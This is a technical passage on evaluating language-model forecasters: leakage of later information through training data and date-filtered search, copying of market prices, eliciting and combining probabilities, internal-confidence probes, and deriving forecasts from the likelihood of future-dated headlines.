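In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) estimate how likely a model is to recall a company's results from the company's name and a date, then test whether the model's forecasts are more accurate where recall is more likely. They found this pattern for share prices and company investment, but it was no longer statistically significant after the training cutoff. An evaluator could use the same method to find the forecasts most likely to have benefited from recall.

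### Reading the instructed-ignorance results again

Li and colleagues found that an instruction to forget leaves 52% of the gap between earlier and later questions. This is a before-and-after comparison, so recency could explain part of what remains. Human forecasters scored similarly on both groups, which makes a difference in difficulty less likely but doesn't rule out recency, because people keep reading the news after a model's knowledge stops at its training cutoff.

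Li and colleagues' other checks are informal versions of the two repairs. The Brier scores of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rose after their own cutoffs by at least twice the largest gap that Zhang and Stadie found without leakage. But Li and colleagues compared quarterly averages, so a steep but gradual rise could look like a jump. They also argue that recency cannot explain DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.1 on questions from the last quarter of 2024, because those questions were one to three months from both models' cutoffs. However, the questions came after GPT-5.1's cutoff and before DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek could also have read legitimate background that GPT-5.1 lacked.

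Leakage is still the most likely explanation for most of the gap, as Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer about NATO suggests. The 52% is a rough upper estimate of how much of the leakage effect remains with the instruction. If leakage explained the whole gap and affected every question equally, the weight on the outcome under the $w(2-w)$ formula would be about 0.32 without the instruction and 0.15 with it.

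Some of the 48% that the instruction removed may come from the model lowering its confidence in outcomes it still recalls, rather than from forecasting without them. A model that recalls an outcome can follow the instruction by moving its forecast from 99% to 75%, which worsens its Brier score and makes it appear to have less information. Its 75% forecasts would then come true nearly every time, so its reliability curve would reflect this adjustment and show little about its calibration under real uncertainty.

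## Keeping later information out of retrieval

Most forecasting systems let the model search for recent news that its training data lack. In a retrospective test, the search tool must return only what was available on the forecast date, so evaluators usually add a date limit to an ordinary web search. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often this fails. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they searched for pages dated before the question opened, and a language model graded about 100 pages per question for later information. Google returned at least one page with a major leak for 71% of the questions and a page that gave the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

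The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that had major leaks. An ordinary search would probably help less, because it would mix about five such pages with some 70 clean ones.

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) made a more realistic comparison. It recorded what commercial search services returned for open market questions in September 2026, then repeated some of the searches after the outcomes were known. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 on 60 questions when given the original results from one service, Tavily. When given results from the repeated searches with a date filter, it scored 0.137 with Tavily and 0.080 with another service, Exa. The filtered results essentially revealed the outcome for 60% of the questions with Tavily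 and 92% with Exa.

### How date filters fail

A page can change after its publication date. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, whose owners had since added launches up to 2023. Some pages change every day. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Yahoo Finance page of past share prices. Its address and indexed date stay the same while its table grows to include the price being forecast.

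An old article can also appear on a page with newer material. El Lahib and colleagues found a 2016 article beside a list of related stories, one of which reported a missile launch in December 2023. Comments and advertisements cause the same problem. A page can also reveal an answer by omission. A CNN timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered a question about whether one would start by 2024.

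Page dates are often wrong or missing. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. Google returned a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize, which the committee announced in October. The date printed on a page can also be wrong. El Lahib and colleagues found a page marked as last updated in 2020 that described Finland joining NATO in 2023. In Tao and colleagues' recordings, only 37% of documents had a date. A strict filter would discard the rest, including many legitimate pages, while Exa's filter let undated pages through.

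Rankings are harder to fix. A search engine can return an old page because of events that happened after it was written. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. The first result had the wrong date. The second explained how the Electoral College works, which has little to do with that date unless one knows about the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. A search for "October 7" before 2022 brought up conflict in the Middle East, while a comparison search for "June 18" brought up nothing unusual.

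Nobody can rerun Google's rankings from 2018, so these examples are only suggestive. *OWE-Bench* (2026) tested a search service that returns only content from before a chosen date, and found that its rankings slightly favoured research papers and software packages that became prominent later. Even so, a model using this service only matched the market price on 150 Polymarket questions, whereas with a publication-date filter alone it beat the market by 0.052 on the Brier score. Later content therefore seems to distort results much more than later rankings do.

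### Screening each page

A second language model can read each page and withhold those with later information. Chai and colleagues also tell this model the answer to the question so it can recognize hints. Screening lowered the scores of five forecasting models by 25 to 37 points out of 100, compared with unrestricted search. The researchers acknowledge that some of this drop may come from withholding too much. In one case, the screening model withheld a page, published two days before an award announcement, that correctly predicted a nomination. Withholding correct predictions makes the test harder than real forecasting.

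Screening can also make the test too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have been misleading before its publisher updated it. When the screening model discards the updated article, it also removes the misleading evidence. Suppose seven of ten articles predict that a bill will pass and three predict that it will fail. The bill fails, and publishers add the result to four of the seven articles that were wrong. After screening, three articles remain on each side. Someone who had read all ten before the vote might have forecast 70% and received a Brier score of 0.49, but a model that reads the remaining six forecasts 50% and receives 0.25. If publishers update wrong articles more often than correct ones, screening will hide overconfidence, because it removes the evidence that would have caused confident mistakes.

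The best remedy is to restore the earlier version of the page. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, do this for Wikipedia, which keeps every revision. For other pages, they use a screening model that is not given the question or the answer. It withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages, and all the screening for the study cost about $1,200. When the same model reviewed 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it found later information in 14 that it had previously passed, though this check would miss any mistake the model made both times.

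### Frozen archives and simpler search

An archive of pages saved before the forecast date needs no screening. Wang and colleagues built one from 20 million news pages and 684 Wikipedia articles, and tested eight models on 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026. The archive alone gave about four fifths of the improvement that the models got from the archive and screened web search together. It was weakest on technology, health and culture, where the decisive evidence is often on a company's or regulator's own site. Screened web search beat the archive by at most about 0.013 on the Brier score for any model. The web also had useful pages that the archive lacked, so leaks that got past the screening probably added very little.

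An archive still needs a search method that does not depend on later events. Wang and colleagues use BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words. They calculate how rare each word is from the archive alone, so later events cannot affect the ranking. But keyword search misses relevant pages that use different words. When Tao and colleagues had Gemini search a question's saved evidence with BM25, it scored 0.249, compared with 0.227 when it read all of it.

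Embedding models handle different wording better because they convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. But an embedding model trained after January 2021 may have learned to associate "jan 6" with the Capitol, so Paleka and colleagues suggest using older models. *FutureSim* (2026) combines keyword search with an embedding model from the Qwen3 family, released in 2025, to search an archive of 7.36 million articles that begins in January 2023. Using this model is reasonable for forecast dates in 2026 but could leak later information for dates in 2023.

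Recording search results while questions are open, as Tao and colleagues did, also preserves the original ranking, but researchers must plan ahead and can't add new searches afterwards. Switching search services changed Gemini's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of four models using the same service.

### Checking the claims in a forecast

Another approach is to examine the reasons a model gives for its forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, use a language model to split each rationale into single factual claims and sort them into nine types. Definitions and stable facts count as safe, and claims about the outcome itself or its consequences always count as leaked. For the other five types, such as events and measurements, whether a claim counts as leaked depends on when the information first became public.

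They then estimate how much each claim matters, using a method from game theory called Shapley values. The forecasting model answers again with different subsets of the claims, and a claim's weight $\phi_i$ is the average change in the prediction score when that claim is added, over every possible order. For example, suppose the score is 0 with no claims, 0.1 with claim A, 0.3 with claim B and 0.5 with both. A adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.15, and B's weight is 0.35. With $\ell_i=1$ for a leaked claim and 0 otherwise, the leaked share of the reasoning is

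$$\frac{\sum_i |\phi_i|\,\ell_i}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

If only B is leaked, the share is 0.35/0.5, or 70%.

One question, with a forecast date of 1 September 2018, was whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. Of Qwen3.5's seven claims, three described the settlement with the US regulator and a fourth gave the $20 million fine. The model dated the settlement to late August, but it happened on 29 September. The leaked share was 46%. The software labelled three dated events from August as timeless definitions, so it never checked their dates. Those events did happen before the forecast date, but the same mistake could make it miss a leak.

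The paper's TimeSPEC method applies similar checks before the forecast is final. The model searches with a date filter and writes a draft. A supervising model removes leaked claims, and the first model searches again if necessary. The final forecast is supposed to use only the claims that passed. The table gives results for 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' training cutoffs. Each cell shows the leaked share and then the Brier score.

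| Model | Instruction only, no search | Date-filtered search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 5.2%, 0.195 | 13.1%, 0.146 | 1.8%, 0.161 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7%, 0.132 | 8.9%, 0.122 | 1.0%, 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0%, 0.161 | 4.7%, 0.158 | 0.8%, 0.161 |

TimeSPEC removed 83% to 89% of the measured leakage from date-filtered search and worsened the Brier score by 0.003 to 0.015. On 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, where the leaked claims must have come almost entirely from search, it reduced the leaked share from 17–19% to 3–4%. Accuracy fell more where later information was more useful. When Qwen3.5 ranked stocks by their returns in the first months of the pandemic, TimeSPEC reduced the correlation with the true ranking from 0.45 to 0.23.

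These figures are good evidence that date-filtered search leaks, but they don't show that TimeSPEC's forecasts are free of later information. The method removes claims using much the same checks that then measure its success. A model can also remember an outcome and support it with old facts. Li and colleagues' results suggest this, since their models' written reasoning almost never mentioned later events. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the knowledge remains in the model's weights. The small loss of accuracy might therefore mean that search had leaked little of importance, or that the final forecasts still relied on memory.

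### Market prices

A market price from the forecast date is not leakage, because a human forecaster could have looked it up. But if a model copies the price, its forecasts reflect the market's calibration instead of its own. Suppose that without market prices, a model assigns 90% to events that happen 70% of the time. If it copies a well-calibrated market, its forecasts will be well calibrated on questions that have a market but still overconfident on questions that don't.

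ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price in the prompt and once without. *The Copier Line* compared 30 pairs of these runs, using an index on which always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and the score rose with the price in 29 of the 30 pairs. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9. This is strong evidence that most of these models' apparent skill on market questions came from the price. The shortfall from 70.9 is less certain, because that figure comes from the whole pool of questions and the 30 pairs may have had an easier or harder mix.

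The analysis also reports that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse than "the price they were handed", and none did significantly better. This overstates the result because the test uses a later price than the one in the prompts. The prompts contain a price from ten days before the forecast date, while ForecastBench's adjusted score compares each forecast with the price on the forecast date. The later price was better by about 0.008 on the Brier score, so a forecaster who copied the supplied price could count as significantly worse than it. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so some may also have looked up a newer price or not used one. In a comparison with the supplied price, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries did no better than that price, but the entries weren't individually tested for significance.

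Similarity to the market price doesn't prove copying either. Of the 531 sets of forecasts, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with market prices, but half the questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and competent forecasters would tend to agree with such prices. The paired runs are more informative because the runs in each pair differ only in the supplied price.

### What to report

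An evaluator should report calibration on the same questions without retrieval, with retrieval but no market prices, and with the market price supplied. When the price is supplied, the evaluator should also show the market's reliability curve alongside the model's and report a separate result for forecasts that differ from the price by more than, say, five percentage points.

Retrieval can change a model's calibration as well as its accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that retrieval reduced the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies for seven of their eight models. The exception was Qwen3.6-35B, whose gap rose from 0.125 to 0.139 even though its Brier score improved.

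Wang and colleagues block 14 prediction-market sites to keep market prices out of retrieval, but a news article may still quote the odds. Tao and colleagues instead hide any result that shows the question's own price. A market page opened after the event is a more serious problem, because its price may reveal the outcome.

Running some questions with unrestricted search also helps, because it shows roughly how well the system scores when the answers are available. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 500 scientific events. If the results with restricted search come close to the unrestricted score, the restriction probably isn't working.

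### Signs of a leak

An auditor should suspect leakage if a system with search beats the market price from the forecast date by a wide margin. A small lead is weaker evidence, since the best three models in Wang and colleagues' study scored slightly better than the market on 54 questions even though little information seems to have leaked.

Leakage also tends to grow with time, because publishers keep updating their pages. El Lahib and colleagues found later information on about 46% of Google's results for questions from 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for questions from 2025. An auditor can therefore check for leakage by repeating the same searches a few months later with the same model and forecast dates. If the scores improve by more than the usual variation between runs, new information is getting into the search results.

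The search logs should contain the full text that the model received, including snippets and sidebars. Software can search the logs for dates after the forecast date, and a language model can look for pages that reveal the outcome. This second model can safely be given the answer, because its judgement doesn't affect what the forecaster sees. It will raise some false alarms. Tao and colleagues' judge flagged 10% of questions even when the search results had been recorded before the outcomes, mostly because the information was already public or the judge had made a mistake.

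The most useful forecasts to check by hand are those near 0 or 100% that turned out to be right when the market was close to 50%. The auditor can remove the suspicious pages and run these questions again. If the forecasts move back towards the market price, the original scores probably depended on leaked information.

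## Asking the model for a probability

The simplest way to get a forecast from a model is to ask for a number. An evaluator who does this should

1. give the model the question, the full resolution rules and the forecast date,
2. ask for one number in a format that software can read,
3. put the same prompt to the model several times,
4. combine the answers by a rule chosen beforehand, and
5. decide beforehand what to do with refusals and failed runs.

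Each of these choices can move the reliability curve even though the model stays the same.

### The question and the answer format

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, used a template that includes most of what a prompt needs. It gave PaLM 2, a Google model, the event's name, the exact condition for a yes, the deadline, the current date and a short description. It also stated how many days were left, so the model didn't have to calculate this. The last line was the start of a sentence giving a prediction between 0 and 100%, which the model completed.

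The prompt should make clear that the number requested is the probability of "yes". Nel asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 apparently gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen, so a confident "no" was counted as a confident forecast of "yes". Its published accuracy scores imply that about 230 of its 300 answers were "no", but only one of its confidence figures was below 50%.

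This matters because Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning harms calibration rests largely on GPT-5.2's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.395. ECE is the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. If GPT-5.2's numbers are read as confidence in its chosen answer, they averaged 80%, while its accuracy was 65%, so it was still overconfident, but by about 15 percentage points overall. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the same mismatch, as it gave about 200 "no" answers but only 42 numbers below 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have followed the instruction. The comparison between models therefore partly measures how they read the prompt. An evaluator can detect the mismatch by checking that each "no" comes with a number below 50%.

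### Combining several answers

The software that runs a model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns. Repeated sampling is only useful if the temperature is well above 0. Pratt and colleagues averaged eight answers at a temperature of 0.01, which would mostly have produced the same number eight times.

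Averaging has a guaranteed benefit for the Brier score. If $K$ runs give forecasts $p_1,\ldots,p_K$ with mean $\bar p$, then for either outcome $y$

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k-\bar p)^2$$

The left side is the average score of the single runs, and the last term is the variance of their forecasts. The mean forecast therefore scores better than the average run by exactly that variance. In *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a single forecast scored 0.1182 on ForecastBench questions and the mean of ten scored 0.1140, which suggests that runs typically differed from their mean by about 6 percentage points. The median scored almost the same as the mean, at 0.1138. On a larger set of market questions, most of the gain came from the first five runs.

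There is no such guarantee for calibration. Suppose half of all questions have a 90% chance of yes and half have a 10% chance. Each run recognizes the type of question correctly three times out of four, and says 70% when it thinks yes is likely and 30% otherwise. Single runs are then perfectly calibrated, because 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. This is what happens with a large number of runs:

| Method | Forecast on the likely questions | Share that resolve yes | Brier score |
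|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Single run | 70% or 30% | 70% of the 70% forecasts | 0.21 |
| Mean | 60% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Median | 70% | 90% | 0.13 |

Combining the runs improves discrimination because errors about the type of question cancel out. But the combined forecasts stay near the middle of the probability range, so they become underconfident, and the mean is pulled toward the middle more than the median is. If single runs are overconfident, this pull can improve calibration.

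*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports a result similar to this example, for a model trained to improve its log score. On 965 test questions, taking the median of five answers improved the Brier score from 0.1665 to 0.1627, but ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.047, an increase small enough to be noise. Still, an evaluator measuring a model's calibration should plot single answers as well as combined ones.

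### Round numbers and extreme values

Models tend to write round numbers. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), which asked models for investment advice, 89% to 100% of the percentages they gave without web search were multiples of 5. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites earlier research in which typical human forecasters also favoured round numbers (multiples of 10%), while superforecasters used single percentage points.

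Rounding does little harm in the middle of the scale, since rounding a calibrated forecast to the nearest 5 points adds only about 0.0002 to the Brier score. It matters more near the ends, because a 1% chance becomes either 0%, which risks an infinite log score, or 5%, which is five times too high. Telling the model to avoid round numbers has not been shown to help. When Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, the Brier score got worse by 0.011, though the change was not statistically significant.

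Many forecasting systems also discourage extreme values. The prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) forbids forecasts of 0 or 1 unless the outcome is impossible or certain. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses software to restrict every submitted forecast to between 2% and 98%. This is a sensible protection against confident mistakes, but it changes the calibration curve. ForecastBench's questions about tenfold jumps in conflict events have almost never resolved yes, so if the limit raises a model's correct forecast of 0.1% to 2%, the model will appear to overestimate the probability of these events. Evaluators should save the number the model wrote before any limit is applied.

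Models may be cautious even without a limit. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models gave less extreme probabilities than prediction markets did, even when the prompt included market data. However, its comparison covers only outcomes that happened, and for those a higher probability always looks better. A calibrated forecaster with less information than the market would also give them lower probabilities. *AIA Forecaster* has better evidence of underconfidence, since moving its combined forecasts further from 50% improved their Brier score, though the underconfidence may be due to the averaging as much as the model.

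### Refusals and failed runs

Schoenegger and colleagues asked four models for 3,800 forecasts each and did not repeat the request when a model refused. GPT-4o left out 4.3% of its forecasts, and Llama 3.1 405B left out 0.8%. Of the 419 missing forecasts, 38% came from a single prompt that allowed models to decline questions they couldn't forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* instead tells the model that it must commit to a probability. Asking for a story set after the event may also get around a refusal, but it produces text about an outcome rather than a stated probability.

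How missing answers are recorded can affect a model's score more than its forecasts do. In early experiments for Murphy's *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Kimi K2.5 submitted an answer on 6.2% of market questions with one version of the software and 82.4% with another. The first version recorded failures as 50%. The second seemed to forecast far better, but Murphy left the comparison out because much of the gain could have come from failing less often. On a reliability curve, the failures would have appeared as a large group of 50% forecasts that the model never made, and the events in that group would have happened at the base rate.

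One failed run can also distort an average. If four runs say 95% and a failed fifth is counted as 50%, the mean falls to 86%. Murphy's alternative is to average the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and convert the result back to a probability, which gives about 91%. Averaging only the four runs that worked is simpler.

Dropping every unanswered question makes a model that refuses the hard ones look better than it is. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* compares two models only on questions that both answered, which is fair but doesn't measure performance on the questions that either model skipped. An evaluator can reasonably retry a fixed number of times, leave any questions still unanswered out of the reliability curve, and report how many there were. For an overall score, the evaluator can fill these gaps with a base rate from earlier questions.

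### Wording and written reasoning

Pratt and colleagues found that PaLM 2 gave consistently higher probabilities when the prompt asked for a rationale first. They suggest that this is why their more elaborate prompts scored worse than the basic one, since most of the events did not happen. That explanation doesn't fit the prompt that supplied a base rate, which did worse mainly on events that did happen, where higher probabilities would have helped.

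They also rewrote each question to ask about the opposite outcome. The model's average probability was 25% for the original events and 60% for their opposites, although the two should add up to 100%. About a quarter of the events seem to have happened, judging by the paper's separate scores for each outcome. The model's average therefore appears about right for the original questions but about 15 percentage points too low for the reversed ones. Averaging the original 25% with the 40% implied by the reversed questions would remove the inconsistency but give about 32%, which is further from the apparent rate than 25% is.

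Schoenegger and colleagues tested 38 prompts on 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs. In their main analysis, only two prompts had a significant effect, and both made the forecasts worse. One asked for Bayesian reasoning (starting from a prior probability and updating it with evidence). It raised the Brier score by 0.030 and moved forecasts furthest from 50%, so it probably caused overconfidence. A simpler analysis found small benefits from three prompts, two of which asked how often similar events happen.

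In this study, asking for step-by-step reasoning slightly lowered the average forecast, from 45.3% to 43.5%, whereas it raised the average with PaLM 2. It also increased the average distance of forecasts from 50%, from 13 points to 17.

Prompt wording can have a small effect on accuracy but a larger one on calibration. In a second experiment with the same questions, the average forecast was 38% with a prompt about base rates and frequencies, and 50% with one that superforecasters wrote, which asks for odds under several conditions. Whatever share of the questions resolved yes, at least one of these averages must have been off by about 6 percentage points or more. A reliability curve from a single prompt doesn't show how much of the error comes from the wording, so an evaluator should test at least two or three wordings and show the curve for each.

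The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. The second experiment included OpenAI's o1, which had the lowest average forecast of the six models, at 41.5%, and was no more accurate than the others. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models for ranges that should contain a future value with a given probability. More reasoning effort generally improved the calibration of these ranges, though GPT-5.1 gained little. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found no consistent benefit, and in the best case only 44% of the models' 95% ranges contained the right value. Its questions were about existing statistics, so poor recall could explain much of the failure.

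*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) reports that more reasoning increased ECE by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 for a Claude model. This result comes from questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. On such questions ECE equals the average confidence, so any increase in confidence counts as worse calibration. Reasoning may have helped on the other questions. For forecasting, it is sensible to treat reasoning effort as part of the prompt, keep it fixed, and report it.

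### Reading the distribution over possible numbers

A written "60%" hides the other numbers that the model might have written. Where a developer reveals token probabilities, an evaluator can use all of them. Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, take a weighted average:

$$\hat P=\frac{q_1P_1+q_2P_2+\cdots+q_nP_n}{q_1+q_2+\cdots+q_n}$$

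Here $P_i$ is a possible forecast and $q_i$ is the probability of its token. The paper starts from the logarithm of $q_i$, which gives the same result. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to "60", 0.3 to "70" and 0.1 to "80". The weighted average is (0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 70 + 0.1 × 80) / 0.9, or about 66%. At a temperature of 0, the model would write 60% every time. Soru and Marshall also calculate the weighted standard deviation, about 7 percentage points in this example, as a measure of uncertainty. It shows how much the model's possible answers vary, but they could vary very little even if all of them are wrong.

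The formula needs only a single run to give roughly the average of many answers sampled at a temperature of 1. It has the same bias toward round numbers. Pratt and colleagues decided against reading token probabilities, partly because "10%" is more common in text than "11%" and may get a higher probability for that reason alone. The method is also less useful after written reasoning. If the reasoning ends with an estimate of 65%, nearly all the probability will be on "65", so the evaluator has to sample several lines of reasoning to see how much the estimate varies.

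Soru and Marshall tested their system on predictions that its own forecast generator had produced in February 2024, and checked the outcomes in October. On 72 test forecasts, the system had a Brier score of 0.186, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o asked in the ordinary way. But the system also searched for news and trends, and it adjusted its forecasts with a correction fitted to the other half of the data. Soru and Marshall didn't test the weighted average separately, so the improvement could have come entirely from the search and the correction.

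### Confidence inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, may also contain information that its stated probability leaves out. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. The model answered questions such as which court would hold a hearing, and stated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input, to predict whether each answer was correct. They repeated this with two general-purpose models.

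| Model | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 |

When the Eternis model stated about 75% confidence, it was right only 44% of the time. But the probe was no better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. With either method, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 76% of the time.

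Sarfati and colleagues ran several controls on the two GLM models. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, and the length of the reasoning did not explain the result for GLM-4.5-Air. They also removed runs in which the reasoning already revealed the final answer or its probability. The probe still discriminated better than stated confidence for GLM-4.5-Air, but its advantage for GLM-4.7-Flash was no longer statistically significant.

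The comparison also favours the probe because the probe learned from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while the stated confidence was not corrected. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Sarfati and colleagues used known answers to correct a model's stated confidence. The corrected confidence had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The forecasting results show that a well-calibrated signal can be extracted from the model, but correcting the stated numbers might give an evaluator much the same benefit.

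They also made a larger Eternis model answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. For this model, the written argument seems to add little to an answer that the prompt has largely determined, so a careful-looking argument is weak evidence for the probability that follows it.

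These results concern confidence in an answer that the model generated itself. If it answers "Westminster Magistrates' Court" with 60% confidence, 60% is also its probability for a hearing there. But the answer doesn't show how the other 40% is divided among other courts, and testing the model on its own answers can't show whether it would give a calibrated probability for a court that someone else named. The probe has the same limitation, because it estimates whether the model's answer is right. An evaluator who needs the probability of a particular event has to ask the model about that event directly.

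## Deriving event probabilities from the likelihood of future-dated text

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, including a news report dated after its training cutoff. An evaluator can derive a forecast from such probabilities without having the model write a number. Base models are good candidates for this method because developers train them to get the best possible log score on the next token, which rewards honest probabilities. This training does not directly reward a model for writing "60%" about events that happen 60% of the time. But it rewards predictions of text, so deriving the probability of an event requires further assumptions about what people write.

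### Three methods

The quickest method is to put a yes-or-no question in the prompt, end it with "Answer:", and look up the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Suppose these are 0.12 and 0.48. The other 0.40 goes to other tokens, such as "The" or "It", so the evaluator divides 0.12 by 0.60, the total for "Yes" and "No", and gets a forecast of 20%. Zhang and Stadie read forecasts this way from the two models in their planted-answer experiment.

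A second method compares rival headlines. The evaluator writes the top of a news page, with an outlet's name and a date just after the event is due, and then adds a headline for one of the outcomes. The headline's score $s$ is the sum of the natural logarithms of its token probabilities, measured in units called nats. The evaluator repeats this with the rival headline and converts the two scores into a probability for the first outcome:

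$$\hat p=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

In the third method, the model writes the articles itself. The evaluator supplies the same future date and a neutral opening, samples several hundred articles at a temperature of 1, and sorts them by outcome. If 90 of 400 articles report a rise in interest rates, 270 report no change and 40 don't mention the decision, the forecast is 90/360, or 25%. Sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points either way. Unlikely events require many more samples, since an outcome with a 1% chance would appear in only about four of the 360 articles.

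The choice between sampling and comparing headlines depends partly on access to the model's probabilities. Sampling works with any model that will write the article. Comparing headlines requires the probabilities of text that the evaluator chose, which usually means using an open model. Some commercial services return probabilities for only the few most likely next tokens. That is often enough for "Yes" and "No", but a word missing from the list has an unknown probability, as Dixon points out, and the evaluator shouldn't count it as zero.

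### A worked example

Suppose a base model's training data end in December 2023, and an evaluator wants the probability that a central bank will raise its interest rate on 12 June 2024. Under a dateline of 13 June, the headline "Central bank raises rates" scores −14.2 nats and "Central bank holds rates" scores −12.9. The difference is −1.3, so the first headline is $e^{-1.3}\approx0.27$ times as likely as the second, and the forecast is 0.27/1.27, or 21%. (This assumes that the bank won't cut its rate. If it might, the evaluator needs a third headline.)

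The gap between the scores could come partly from the wording, because "holds rates" may be the more common phrase. To check, the evaluator removes the dateline and scores the headlines again. The scores are now −12.0 and −11.5, so the "holds" headline scores 0.5 nats higher even without a date. Subtracting this from the original gap leaves a difference of −0.8 nats, and the forecast rises to 31%.

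Newspapers may also cover the two outcomes unequally. If they would give a rise three times as much coverage as a hold, the original ratio of 0.27 overstates the odds of a rise by a factor of three. Dividing by three gives 0.09, which lowers the forecast to 8%.

These forecasts differ by a factor of almost four, although the model and the event are the same. To see which is right, it helps to write the ratio of the two headline probabilities as a product:

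$$\text{headline ratio}=\text{event odds}\times R\times W$$

The event odds are the chance of a rise divided by the chance of a hold. $R$ is how many more reports a rise gets than a hold, and $W$ compares how often those reports use the exact words that the evaluator chose. Without the dateline, $R$ and $W$ should be about the same, but the event odds are now the usual odds over the period that the training text covers. Dividing the dated ratio by the undated one therefore cancels $R$ and $W$ together and leaves

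$$\frac{\text{event odds in June 2024}}{\text{usual event odds}}=e^{-0.8}\approx0.45$$

Correcting with the undated scores therefore removes the base rate as well as the effect of the wording. The 31% is correct only if rises and holds have been equally common in the past. If the bank usually raises its rate at one meeting in five, the usual odds of a rise are 0.25. The odds for June are then 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.11, so the forecast should be 10%.

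This also explains the 8%. If rises get three times the coverage and the wording is neutral, the undated scores imply that the bank usually raises its rate at about 17% of meetings, and starting from that base rate gives 8% again. Making both corrections would give 13%, which is wrong because it corrects for news coverage twice. When a reliable base rate is available, the undated comparison is the better correction because it doesn't require guessing how newspapers choose their stories, but it assumes that their habits haven't changed since the cutoff.

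### Other ways in which text and events differ

Newspapers can report the same decision in many ways. Suppose "Central bank hikes rates" scores −14.0 and "Central bank leaves rates unchanged" scores −15.0. Adding these headlines to the original pair raises the uncorrected forecast from 21% to 35%, because the second headline about a rate rise is more likely than the first. The evaluator has no natural place to stop adding variants. Sampling whole articles avoids this problem, since a reader can recognize a rise in any wording, but it doesn't remove the effect of unequal coverage.

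Longer headlines also score lower, because every extra token multiplies in another probability below 1. Researchers often compensate by dividing each score by the number of tokens, but this is unjustified when the aim is a probability. If the headline about a rise had six tokens and the one about a hold had five, the averages would be −2.37 and −2.58, and the forecast probability of a rise would jump to 55%. It is safer to use a single opening, such as "The central bank voted on Wednesday to", and compare the probabilities of "raise", "hold" and "cut" as the next word. This also reduces the number of paraphrases, though the probability of "keep" still has to be added to that of "hold", and "increase" to "raise".

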